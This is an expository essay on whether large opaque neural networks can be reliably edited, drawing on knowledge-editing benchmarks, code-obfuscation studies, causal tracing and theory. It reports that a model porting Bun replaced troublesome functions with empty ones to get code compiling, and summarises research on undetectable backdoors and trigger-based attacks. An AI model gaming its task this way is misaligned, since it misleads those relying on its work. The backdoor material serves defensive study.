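# Whether very large, opaque AI systems can be reliably edited to change their behaviour

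## What editing an opaque system means

Editing an AI system means altering a finished system so that one chosen behaviour changes and the rest stays as it was. The system may be an ordinary program, which runs on lines of code, or a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The owners of either can change any part they like, but once the system is large enough, they often do not know what each part is for, and so do not know which part to change. A targeted edit tries to change only the chosen behaviour by altering a small, chosen part of the system. A network's owners also have two less precise methods. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on new examples, and can change any weight the engineers have not held fixed. Full retraining builds a new network from the start, with different data or a different objective.

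A minor misbehaviour in OpenAI's models illustrates the problem. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. One stage of training rewards some outputs over others, and the reward meant to encourage that personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it, and OpenAI's engineers later found many examples of the words in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5.

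OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so engineers added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, the company's coding tool. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and forbade talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and the like unless the user's request clearly called for it. None of these fixes was a targeted edit. OpenAI could set any of GPT-5.5's weights to any value, but its account mentions no attempt to find and change the ones behind the habit. Perhaps the other fixes were easier. The question is whether such an attempt could have worked, and whether anyone could have known beforehand that it would.

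### Networks and compiled programs

Researchers who try to work out what the parts of a network do often compare their work to reverse engineering a program. In Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the network's weights correspond to the program's binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from readable source code. The network's architecture corresponds to the machine that runs the binary. Activations, the intermediate values that the network computes while processing an input, correspond to the contents of memory, and single neurons or directions in the space of activations correspond to the program's variables.

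Olah emphasizes variables most. The statement y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, and a weight is likewise meaningless to someone who does not know what the activations on either side of it represent. Changing the 5 to a 6 is trivial, but an editor has to know what x is to know that this is the line to change. People can work out what the variables mean in compiled programs, even ones as large as an operating system, partly because most bytes of memory hold one thing each. Some neurons also represent one thing each, but many represent several because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

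A network differs from a program in more than its awkward memory layout, and the other differences matter once the aim is to change the system as well as understand it.

Because a network's weights are continuous, an engineer can raise one by a thousandth, and the outputs will usually shift only a little. Code has no equivalent small change, since flipping a single bit in a binary may turn one instruction into another and crash the program.

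Every weight can also affect the network's output on every input. A programmer can put new behaviour behind an "if", so that it does nothing on inputs that never reach that branch. A standard network runs the same multiplications whatever the input is, so an edit meant for some inputs can generally affect others too. Exceptions include units whose activation happens to be zero and designs that send each piece of text through only some of their blocks.

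Then there are gradients. Suppose L is a number that measures how far the network's output on some example is from the output the engineers want, and θ is the list of all the weights. The gradient ∇L holds one entry per weight, giving the rate at which L changes as that weight moves. For a small change δ to the weights,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L · δ,

so moving each weight slightly against its own entry brings the output closer to the wanted one. Nothing comparable exists for a codebase, where no calculation tells a programmer which way to move each character. In this respect a network is much easier to change than code that nobody can read. But the gradient covers only the examples that went into L, and it holds only for small steps. An engineer could compute in moments how to make "goblin" less likely in one particular answer. The calculation would not reveal what the same step does to a bedtime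 story about goblins.

### Would unreadable code be easier?

Some researchers conclude that AI should be built from something more legible than a neural network. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that the legibility of the alternatives is mostly an illusion created by labels. His example is a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which wets the pavement and makes it slippery. If the labels "rain" and "sprinkler" are replaced with random strings, the diagram is no longer transparent, even though its mathematics is unchanged. For Wentworth, interpretability is the work of connecting a system's internal symbols to things in the world, and a label doesn't establish that connection. Someone who finds a node named "tree" still has to check that it tracks trees, as they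 would with an unnamed neuron.

Steven Byrnes, commenting on the post, agrees with the point but thinks the title overstates it. Deep learning is plainly less interpretable than another method if it needs 5,000 unlabelled parameters for a task and the other method needs 5, but nobody can interpret either if the numbers are a quadrillion and a trillion.

Byrnes took the argument further in 2024, in an exchange under Mayer's *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, a proposal to design the algorithms of intelligence by hand. Mayer objected to Wentworth that a network may do modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, and that this procedure is harder to follow, even written out in Python, than the obvious Python program. Byrnes replied that the obvious program contains no unlabelled parameters, which no system for a real-world task could match. He thought it fairer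 to compare an image classifier with 100 million weights to one made of 5 million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. He granted that the Python is less inscrutable, but not by a huge margin.

Mayer answered that code is discrete, which makes it easier to prove things about and to transform into a structure that a person can follow more easily, without changing what the program does. Byrnes replied that proofs cannot settle what an AI will do in the real world, because the real world is not part of the formal system. Byrnes also argued that simplifying transformations would only take the code from "even more inscrutable" to "inscrutable", since the visual world is itself complicated.

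Byrnes's argument about reading code seems stronger than Mayer's. *Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) describes the same problem in ordinary JavaScript, where each line is legible but the whole program is not. But Mayer's points carry more weight for editing. Proving that two versions of a program behave identically except on certain inputs does not require knowing what the variables mean or modelling the outside world. Such a proof shows only that the edit left other behaviour unchanged. An editor also needs the new behaviour to appear wherever it should, and that does depend on meaning, because a proof cannot pick out "every picture of a tree" in a program where nobody knows which variables concern trees. Unreadable code therefore probably has a real advantage in limiting what a change affects, but a much smaller one in making the change apply everywhere it should.

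### The parts of a transformer

Most research on editing networks concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, and each of its vectors has 768 numbers.

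A layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes the step as

h = x + Attn(LN(x))

x′ = h + FFN(LN(h))

where x is the vector entering the layer, x′ is the vector leaving it, and LN is a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a steady range. Attn is attention, which consists of several heads working side by side. FFN is the feed-forward block. (Some model families compute the two in parallel from the same input.) As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) spells out, attention heads take in the vectors at the current and all earlier positions in the text, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately. Attention, in other words, is how information travels from one word to another.

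The feed-forward block consists of independent units, or neurons. In Oskin's notation, unit u has a row of weights w and a column of weights c. Given an input z, the unit computes its activation, the number a = φ(w · z), where φ is a fixed curve, and adds a times c to the running total. The row w therefore determines which inputs activate the unit, and the column c determines what it adds. GPT-2 small has 3,072 such units in each layer. A unit can look like a stored rule, "given this, add that", which an editor might hope to rewrite.

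The running total, called the residual stream, is the only route from one part of the network to another. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) expresses the vector that reaches any layer as an exact sum of the token's initial vector, a vector for its position in models that use one, and everything that earlier heads and neurons have added. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the total into a score for each possible next token.

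*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the contributions add up, so any component can influence any later one, even many layers on. Programmers limit what each function can access so that they can change one without thinking about all the others. A transformer's only such boundary is the order of its layers. Wang counts about 630 million candidate connections between components in GPT-2 small and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B, which is itself small by current standards.

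### Measuring an edit

Researchers usually test editing methods by changing a single fact. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Trinity College" when asked which university Watts Humphrey attended. The edit should change the answer to "University of Michigan". Researchers then use four measures to assess the edit.

| Measure | A prompt after the edit | The answer that counts as a pass |
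|---|---|---|
| Success rate | What university did Watts Humphrey attend? | University of Michigan |
| Generality | At which university did Watts Humphrey study? | University of Michigan |
| Locality | Which university did some unrelated person attend? | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | Which city did Watts Humphrey live in during his university studies? | Ann Arbor, where the old answer implied Dublin |

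Each score is the share of such prompts that the edited model passes. Yao and colleagues call the success rate "reliability", while *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) calls it "rewrite accuracy". Portability covers several kinds of consequence. In an example from the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), if an edit changes who is President of the USA, the model should also give the new president's party correctly.

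None of these numbers means much on its own. Locality compares the edited model with the original, not with the truth, so an unedited model scores perfectly. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) reports that an unedited model had a locality of 100% and a success rate of 0.8% on CounterFact, a standard collection of false statements for researchers to install. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned one part of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on the same collection, the success rate was 99.9% and the locality 1%. Oskin accordingly treats editability as a trade-off, because any edit will take hold if it is made strong enough and do no harm if it is made weak enough.

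The scores also depend on which prompts the testers choose. ROME is a method that finds the weights thought to hold a fact and rewrites them with a formula. It reached 94% locality on GPT-J with CounterFact's own unrelated prompts. When Yao and colleagues put the edited statement in front of the unrelated prompt, locality was 50%. Portability can also be low, even when the edit itself succeeds. On a set of ordinary questions, ROME had a success rate of 99%, but the edited model drew the right one-step consequence 51% of the time.

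### Four tests of reliability

Besides scoring well on tests of single facts, a dependable edit should hold throughout its intended scope and change nothing outside it. Its effects should be predictable in advance, and it should survive many further edits.

An edit's scope is easy to state for a single fact, such as which university Watts Humphrey attended, but hard to state for almost anything else. OpenAI searched its training data for other creatures and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit as goblins and gremlins, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. An edit that suppressed "goblin" but left "gremlin" in place would be too narrow, and one that stopped the model from helping with a fantasy novel would be too broad. Somebody has to decide which cases the edit should cover, because that can't be calculated from the weights.

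It is also hard to check that an edit has not harmed anything else the system does, because there is too much to test. Locality scores use a sample of prompts, so they can reveal damage but cannot rule it out on untested prompts, and the owner may care most about rare behaviour that the sample misses.

Researchers compute all four measures after the edit, so none of them measures how well its effects can be predicted. An owner who can learn what an edit does only by making it is running an experiment each time. When Yao and colleagues moved to larger models, ROME had a success rate of 99% on GPT-NeoX-20B but 22% on OPT-13B for the same kind of edit. They later traced the failure to ROME's formula, which requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse in OPT-13B. An engineer who knew to look could have checked this in advance, but nobody yet has such a check for most failures.

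Durability is easy to overlook because researchers usually make one edit, measure it and undo it before making the next. When Yao and colleagues left the edits in place, ROME did well up to 10 edits but had deteriorated by 100. In a more recent comparison by Jung and colleagues, also with edits made one after another, ROME finished with a success rate of 4% on a set of ordinary questions, compared with 28% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect existing knowledge, kept 91% of its edits on the same questions, but only 38% of the unrelated answers stayed the same.

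## Changing programs that people cannot read

Engineers sometimes have to change a program whose source code they have lost or never had. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the car in a racing game from running out of fuel. The engineer first reproduces the behaviour by starting a race and watching the fuel reading fall. With a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and displays its memory, the engineer can then look for the place in memory that held 80 when the screen showed 80 and 79 when it showed 79. The debugger can also pause the game each time an instruction writes to that place, and one of those instructions subtracts the fuel. The engineer replaces it with an instruction that does nothing, races again to see whether the fuel stays level, and reruns whatever tests the game has.

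This kind of edit requires almost no understanding of the game as a whole. It fails when other code depends on the changed instruction in a way that the trace did not reveal. A trace covers only the code that ran while the engineer was watching. For example, if the game uses one routine to count down both fuel and laps, an edit that stops the fuel from running out could also stop the race from ending. Reading the whole program might reveal the other uses, but the engineer cannot do that here.

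### How far obfuscation slows people down

The fuel task comes from a set of five experiments on obfuscated code. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, gave 74 students two small Java programs, the racing game and a chat client, each a little over 1,000 lines long. The students answered questions about how the programs worked and then tried to change the code. They worked from decompiled code, which a tool reconstructs from the compiled program, and they could run the programs and use a debugger.

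Some students got clear code, and others got code in which random strings replaced the names of classes, fields and operations. A third version kept the names but added opaque predicates, which are conditions that always give the same result, though this is hard to tell from reading the code. Each one guards junk code that never runs, and these additions roughly tripled the programs' length. The table shows how many of the attempted changes were correct.

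| Students | Clear code | Random names | Opaque predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Master's (Trento) | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | |
| 22 PhD (Turin) | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | |
| 16 Master's (Sannio) | 21 of 32 | | 22 of 28 |
| 13 Master's (Trento) | | 6 of 8 | 9 of 12 |
| 13 Bachelor's (East London) | | 0 of 17 | 2 of 21 |

Over the first two groups, random names cut the share of correct changes from 86% to 53%. The PhD students who succeeded with random names took 9.9 minutes on average, compared with 4.5 on clear code. Opaque predicates raised the time from 5.6 to 8.6 minutes but did not lower the share of correct changes. The researchers compared the two kinds of obfuscation directly in the last two groups and found no significant difference in the share of correct changes, so the evidence that random names do more harm is indirect. It does fit Olah's point that an editor has to know what the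 variables stand for, since renaming leaves a program's whole structure in place and removes only the clues to its meaning.

*Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella, 2016) tested VarMerge, a method of obfuscating a program's data, on two C applications. Students working on the obfuscated versions made successful changes at a sixth of the rate of those working on the originals.

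These are fairly modest delays. One PhD student made the fuel inexhaustible in the renamed game in less than a minute. But the programs were tiny, and nobody knows whether the delay grows in proportion to a program's size or much faster. The experiments also measured only the success rate of the edits and not their locality, which an owner would want to know too. Ceccato and colleagues counted a change as correct if it passed tests of the scenario that the student had been asked to alter, and they acknowledge that they did not test for damage elsewhere.

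### How often a random change does no visible harm

Separate research measures how easily changes damage code. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random changes to 22 programs, ranging from sorting routines of about 35 lines to an audio encoder of 59,000. Each change copied, deleted or swapped statements or machine instructions in code that the program's tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the changed programs still passed every test, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2%. When several variants compiled to the same machine code, the researchers counted them once, so trivial reshuffling doesn't explain the result.

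Weak tests might be one reason that programs still pass their tests after random changes, but they are probably not the only one. The sorting routines had tests that ran every statement, and about 27% of random changes to the routines still passed. The researchers examined 35 surviving variants of one routine by hand and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, and ten had altered internal values without affecting the result.

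Code is therefore less brittle than the example of a single flipped bit suggests. But a side experiment by Schulte and colleagues is more worrying for anyone editing a program. They replaced the tests for the same sorting routine with one that required only that the program compile and finish without crashing. With this test, 84.8% of the changes passed, compared with about a quarter when the tests checked the output. So more than half of all random changes apparently produced a program that ran to the end and gave the wrong answer. Broken code often gives no sign of being broken, so an engineer finds the damage only by testing for it.

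However, good tests can partly make up for not understanding a program. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 random variants of each that passed the existing tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the planted bug. Such a fix can be produced without understanding the program, but picking it out from 5,000 variants requires a test that detects the bug.

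### Language models as readers of obfuscated code

Language models may be able to read programs that people cannot. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) introduces BinDeobfBench, the largest benchmark of this ability. The benchmark applies up to six obfuscation methods at once to 2,092 small C and C++ programs, including junk branches and needlessly complicated arithmetic. A decompiler turns the result into pseudocode, an approximate reconstruction of the source, and the model has to rewrite the pseudocode as it would have looked without obfuscation.

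The models made the code much easier to read. Where the obfuscation consisted of junk branches, DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, cut a standard estimate of reading effort by 63%. It is less clear whether the rewritten code still did the same thing. The researchers could not test it, because pseudocode doesn't run, so they scored how similar its meaning was to the original's. The obfuscated version behaves exactly like the original, so a perfect measure would have given it 100%, but it scored 71.0%. DeepSeek-R1's version scored 69.4%, and no model improved on the obfuscated code by more than 2.3 points. On code obfuscated with all six methods at once, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9% and a smaller model fine-tuned for deobfuscation scored 58.3%.

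The measure is rough, so these numbers do not prove that the models introduced errors. But the models' versions were easier to read without being demonstrably more accurate, which is a problem for anyone who intends to edit them. If a model's tidy version omits a rare special case, an engineer who edits and ships that version will omit it too.

An exact test would require an answer that can be found only by reading the program correctly. Reverse engineers use puzzles like this, called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to recover a hidden string. *Reveree* (2026) notes that researchers like them because a program can check the answer. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes one such trial from April 2026, in which the company's engineers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a short password-checking program in 22 versions produced with Tigress, an academic obfuscator.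 The model had to recover the password without running the program, which meant working out the algorithm exactly. Two versions hung and produced no result.

| Obfuscation methods applied | Passwords recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 |
| One | 4 of 6 |
| Two | 3 of 6 |
| Heavier combinations | 0 of 7 |

The clear version took the model less than two minutes and cost $0.43. The model took 25 minutes and $6.00 to solve a version that used virtualization, which translates a program into the instructions of an invented machine and includes an interpreter for that machine. When the engineers reran six of the solved versions with the most aggressive settings, the model solved all six again, though one cost 4.5 times as much as before.

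The failures were partly due to the limited budget. A second copy of the model supervised the first, graded its work and stopped it when it seemed stuck, usually after a few dollars of spending. In the test with two nested layers of virtualization, the model had worked out the instructions of one invented machine before it ran out of budget. It might have finished with more money and some guidance, as the engineers suggest. The test also used only one short program, and the company that ran it has a commercial interest in malware analysis.

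Published results on ordinary compiled code may give too favourable an impression. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) notes that many studies exclude obfuscated programs because language models struggle with them. But the models in BinDeobfBench date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic has built stronger models than Opus 4.6, so current systems can probably read more than these tests suggest.

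### What the tests did in the Bun port

In May 2026, one of those stronger models, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days, with about 64 copies of the model working in parallel at the busiest times. Sumner puts the cost at around $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026) checked one of Sumner's claims, that Anthropic's own coding tool already runs on the port, and found a version number in his copy of the tool that matched the unreleased Rust version of Bun.

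The port depended on Bun's tests. They are written in TypeScript and check Bun from the outside, so the same tests could run on both the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Once the new code compiled and ran, most of the remaining work was fixing failures, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port when all the tests passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running. He had reason to check, since the model had earlier replaced some troublesome functions with empty ones when he asked it to get the code to compile.

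Even so, Sumner lists 19 known regressions, behaviours that worked before the port and broke afterwards. One involved a line that looked like a safety check but also added a file to a list. In Zig, the line runs in every version of the program. Its closest equivalent in Rust is left out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added to the list there, although the developers' own version worked correctly. In another case, a placeholder number lowered the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the new limit. A million checks missed these hidden dependencies, even though people could read the code.

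Some tests also required behaviour that was an accident of how the old program worked. One required Bun to report an error when given a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The new version used less memory for each level, so it read the file and failed the test.

The port does not prove that AI can now edit programs nobody understands, because Sumner knew the code well, spent hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and read much of the old and new code side by side. He also wanted to keep the behaviour the same, so the old program defined what the new one should do in every case. An engineer making a targeted edit has no such reference for the new behaviour. But the tests did not depend on anyone being able to read Bun, so an owner of unreadable code who has tests that thorough can probably make large changes with a tolerable number of accidents.

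### What no method can check

Tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour, so an owner might prefer a tool that examines the edited code and proves that it behaves as intended. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, shows that no such tool can work for every program.

Suppose someone had a checker that could decide, for any program, whether it will ever print the word "goblin". Take any program P and write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "goblin". The new program prints the word if P finishes and never prints it if P runs forever. The checker could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. The same argument rules out a checker for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs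 behave identically either, so Schulte and colleagues compared compiled code instead when they removed duplicates.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but an editor may still find it easy to prove something about a particular program. The theorem also does not strictly apply to a transformer with a maximum input length, because such a network has a finite number of possible inputs and someone could in principle try them all. In practice there are too many to try. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 at a time, which makes more than 10^4800 full-length inputs.

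The owner of any program, however unreadable, can also change its behaviour by writing a wrapper that gives a new answer on certain inputs and runs the old program on all the others. But the owner has to specify which inputs need the new answer, which is hard for a habit like OpenAI's goblins.

### How unreadable a program can be

Practical obfuscation slows people down without stopping them, so cryptographers have asked whether stronger obfuscation is possible. Ideally, obfuscated code would reveal nothing beyond what a person could learn by running it on inputs of their choice. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

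Their counterexample uses two secret numbers, α and β, both too long to guess, and two programs:

C(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

C takes a number as its input, while D takes the code of another program. Someone who can only send inputs to C and read the answers will practically never try α, so they cannot tell C from a program that always outputs 0. They also have no code for C to give to D. Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can run D on C and get the answer 1, whereas the answer would be 0 if C always output 0. They have learned something that they could not learn from the programs' behaviour alone, and scrambling cannot prevent this because the scrambled code still has to work. Barak and colleagues then combined the two programs into one.

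The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute exactly the same thing and both are scrambled, no efficient method should be able to tell which scrambled version came from which program. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) showed how to achieve this, provided that certain problems are as hard as cryptographers already believe. Known constructions are far too slow for ordinary software.

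Such scrambling would remove the evidence that an editor needs for tracing. The editor could not tell from the scrambled code whether a programmer had written the fuel subtraction as one clear line or scattered it across a hundred functions. The editor could still observe how the program behaves and put a wrapper around it.

### A mark that no efficient editor can remove

These results concern reading programs. Research on software watermarks is directly relevant to editing them, because a watermark is a feature that the program's maker wants to keep and someone else wants to edit out.

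Indistinguishability obfuscation at first seems to help someone trying to remove a mark from a program. If the marked program computes exactly what the unmarked one did, scrambling it this way produces a program that no efficient method can tell from a scrambled copy of the unmarked one. Any test for the mark must then treat the two alike, so the mark is gone. Barak and colleagues made this argument in 2001.

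In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2016) found that the conclusion reverses if the marked program may differ from the original on a fraction of inputs too small for any user to notice. They assumed that indistinguishability obfuscation exists and considered certain cryptographic programs, such as those that compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The editor has the program's complete code and may change any part of it, but the researchers proved that no efficient editor can produce an unmarked version that gives the right output on even a small fraction of inputs.

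This is the clearest proof that full access to a system does not guarantee the ability to edit it, but it depends heavily on the kind of program. Nobody can work out a pseudorandom function from examples of its output. If a function can be learned that way, however, an editor can run the marked program on ordinary inputs and build a new program from the outputs, with no reason to expect the mark to carry over.

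### Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

Two papers from 2024 use this idea to defend against backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only on rare inputs called triggers. Earlier work had found that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish a model with a backdoor from one without. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that an owner can sometimes remove such a backdoor without finding it or even knowing whether it exists.

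The simplest version applies when the right answers follow a linear function f. For any number or vector r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

An owner who does not trust the model's answer on x can choose r at random, ask about x + r and about r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each question looks random on its own, so a model that is wrong only on rare inputs will probably answer both correctly. The owner repeats this with other values of r and takes the typical result. The full proofs also handle noisy answers and inputs outside the range where the model is accurate. A more demanding method builds a complete replacement model from the old one's answers. This works when a few periodic patterns account for most of the right answers.

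Both methods require the task to have a simple mathematical structure, whatever the inside of the model looks like, and no one has shown that the right answers to ordinary questions in English have such a structure. Neither method is a targeted edit, because the linear method leaves the model unchanged and works around the bad behaviour, while the other replaces the model.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, asked more generally which systems an owner can defend. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen trigger and the same on almost all other inputs. The defender is given either the original or the altered function, together with an input, and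 has to judge whether the input is the trigger.

The defender can win efficiently if an efficient algorithm can learn functions of the given type from examples. The defender learns a copy of the function from its answers on random inputs, then compares the copy with the original on the suspicious input. The trigger was almost certainly not among the random inputs, so a disagreement suggests that the suspicious input is the trigger. For small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, defending is easier than learning. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender can win for programs in general, even those of moderate size. The defender in this game only has to recognise a bad input when it arrives, which seems easier than repairing the program so that no bad input remains.

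### Why these theorems do not settle the case of trained networks

The impossibility results all show that some program exists for which every method fails. People designed these programs to defeat such methods, using secret keys or scrambling that the editor cannot undo. In ordinary training, nobody designs the network to resist editing; gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs, and the usual objective does not reward being hard to edit. It would be strange if this process produced the equivalent of strong cryptography throughout a network, though nobody has proved that it cannot do so anywhere.

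Cohen and colleagues' watermarking theorem concerns programs that compute pseudorandom functions, which cannot feasibly be learned from examples. A language model's behaviour did come from examples, so training can evidently produce most of it again. An owner who failed to edit out some behaviour could therefore retrain the whole model on different data, though at great expense.

But a system can be hard to edit even if nobody made it so on purpose. Bun's misleading safety check was an accident, and nobody designed superposition into networks. If an outsider has tampered with the weights or the training data, the network does have an adversary, so the theorems about backdoors become much more relevant. For a network that nobody has tampered with, there is currently no mathematical guarantee that a targeted edit will work and no proof that it must fail.

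## Finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour

The engineer who edited the racing game could pause it each time an instruction changed the fuel reading, and only a few instructions did. In a transformer, nearly every component adds something to the residual stream on every input, so this method would not narrow the search much. Researchers instead alter some of the network's activations while it runs, see how much the answer changes, and treat the parts that make the most difference as candidates for editing.

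### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known method of this kind, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and used it to decide where ROME should make its edits. Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the right answer is "Seattle". The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model normally and save all its activations. When Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced this prompt, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
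2. Run the model again, but add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they reach the first layer. The later layers now have little to indicate which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. Run it a third time with the same noise. At one token and one layer, swap the corrupted vector for the one saved in step 1, and let the later layers carry on from there. Record the new probability.
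4. Repeat step 3 for every other token and layer. GPT-J has 28 layers and this prompt has nine tokens, so a full map of that model would take 252 runs.

If restoring one vector brought the probability back to 0.4, for example, that vector would have recovered 43% of what the noise removed.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

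A strong effect shows that a vector carries enough information to bring the answer back, but not which weights put the information there, because the vector leaving layer 15 includes everything that earlier layers have added. Meng and colleagues traced the feed-forward blocks and the attention heads separately. At the last token of the name, the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. In another test, the researchers restored vectors in the lowest layers while holding the feed-forward blocks above them at their corrupted values, and the restored vectors lost their effect. They inferred that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in a name and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies this to the end of the prompt.

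Tracing still gives only a coarse location, because researchers who trace feed-forward blocks usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once. Researchers also add noise only to the subject of the prompt, so tracing reveals little about the parts of the network that determine that the answer should be a city.

### Whether tracing finds the best place to edit

ROME edits one layer near the middle of the range that tracing picks out on average, which is layer 6 in GPT-J. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing also works for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to install a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that people usually edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing finds the right place to edit, an edit should work better at a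 layer where that fact has a strong tracing effect.

Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work better where tracing showed a larger effect. At layer 6, tracing effect and edit success had a weak negative correlation (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

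These percentages are slightly weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from its failures at that layer, and tracing had few other failures to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, which spreads a similar change over several layers, and fine-tuning limited to one layer or to five. They applied all four methods to five versions of the task, including some in which knowing a fact's location should help more.

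| Task | What the edit should do to "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when the name is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when the name is noisy |

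Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. Much of the variation remained unexplained, but adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. That largest gain was on fact forcing, the task most like tracing and the least useful in practice, and knowing where a fact was stored did not help even with erasing it.

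The result held when the researchers scored edits on reworded and unrelated prompts, used a second collection of facts, or located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise. It also held in GPT-2 XL. But both models are small by current standards, and all the facts were short English statements, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of behaviour.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing could be right about where a fact is and still be useless for choosing where to change it, because all the layers add to the same residual stream and an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. If layer 17 adds "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 may still succeed by adding enough of "Paris". ROME is well suited to this because it searches for an addition that makes the whole network give the new answer, with all the later layers running as usual. As Hase and colleagues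 put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also point out a difficulty with their hypothesis. Rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it must matter to some extent where information enters.

Tracing did help researchers design ROME by drawing their attention to the last token of the subject's name. ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets another. But once an editor has settled on a layer that generally works well, tracing each new fact seems to be wasted effort. The results also weaken the common argument that a successful edit to one part of a network proves that part is responsible for a behaviour, since the same edit might have worked just as well elsewhere.

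### Editing where the model looks up a fact

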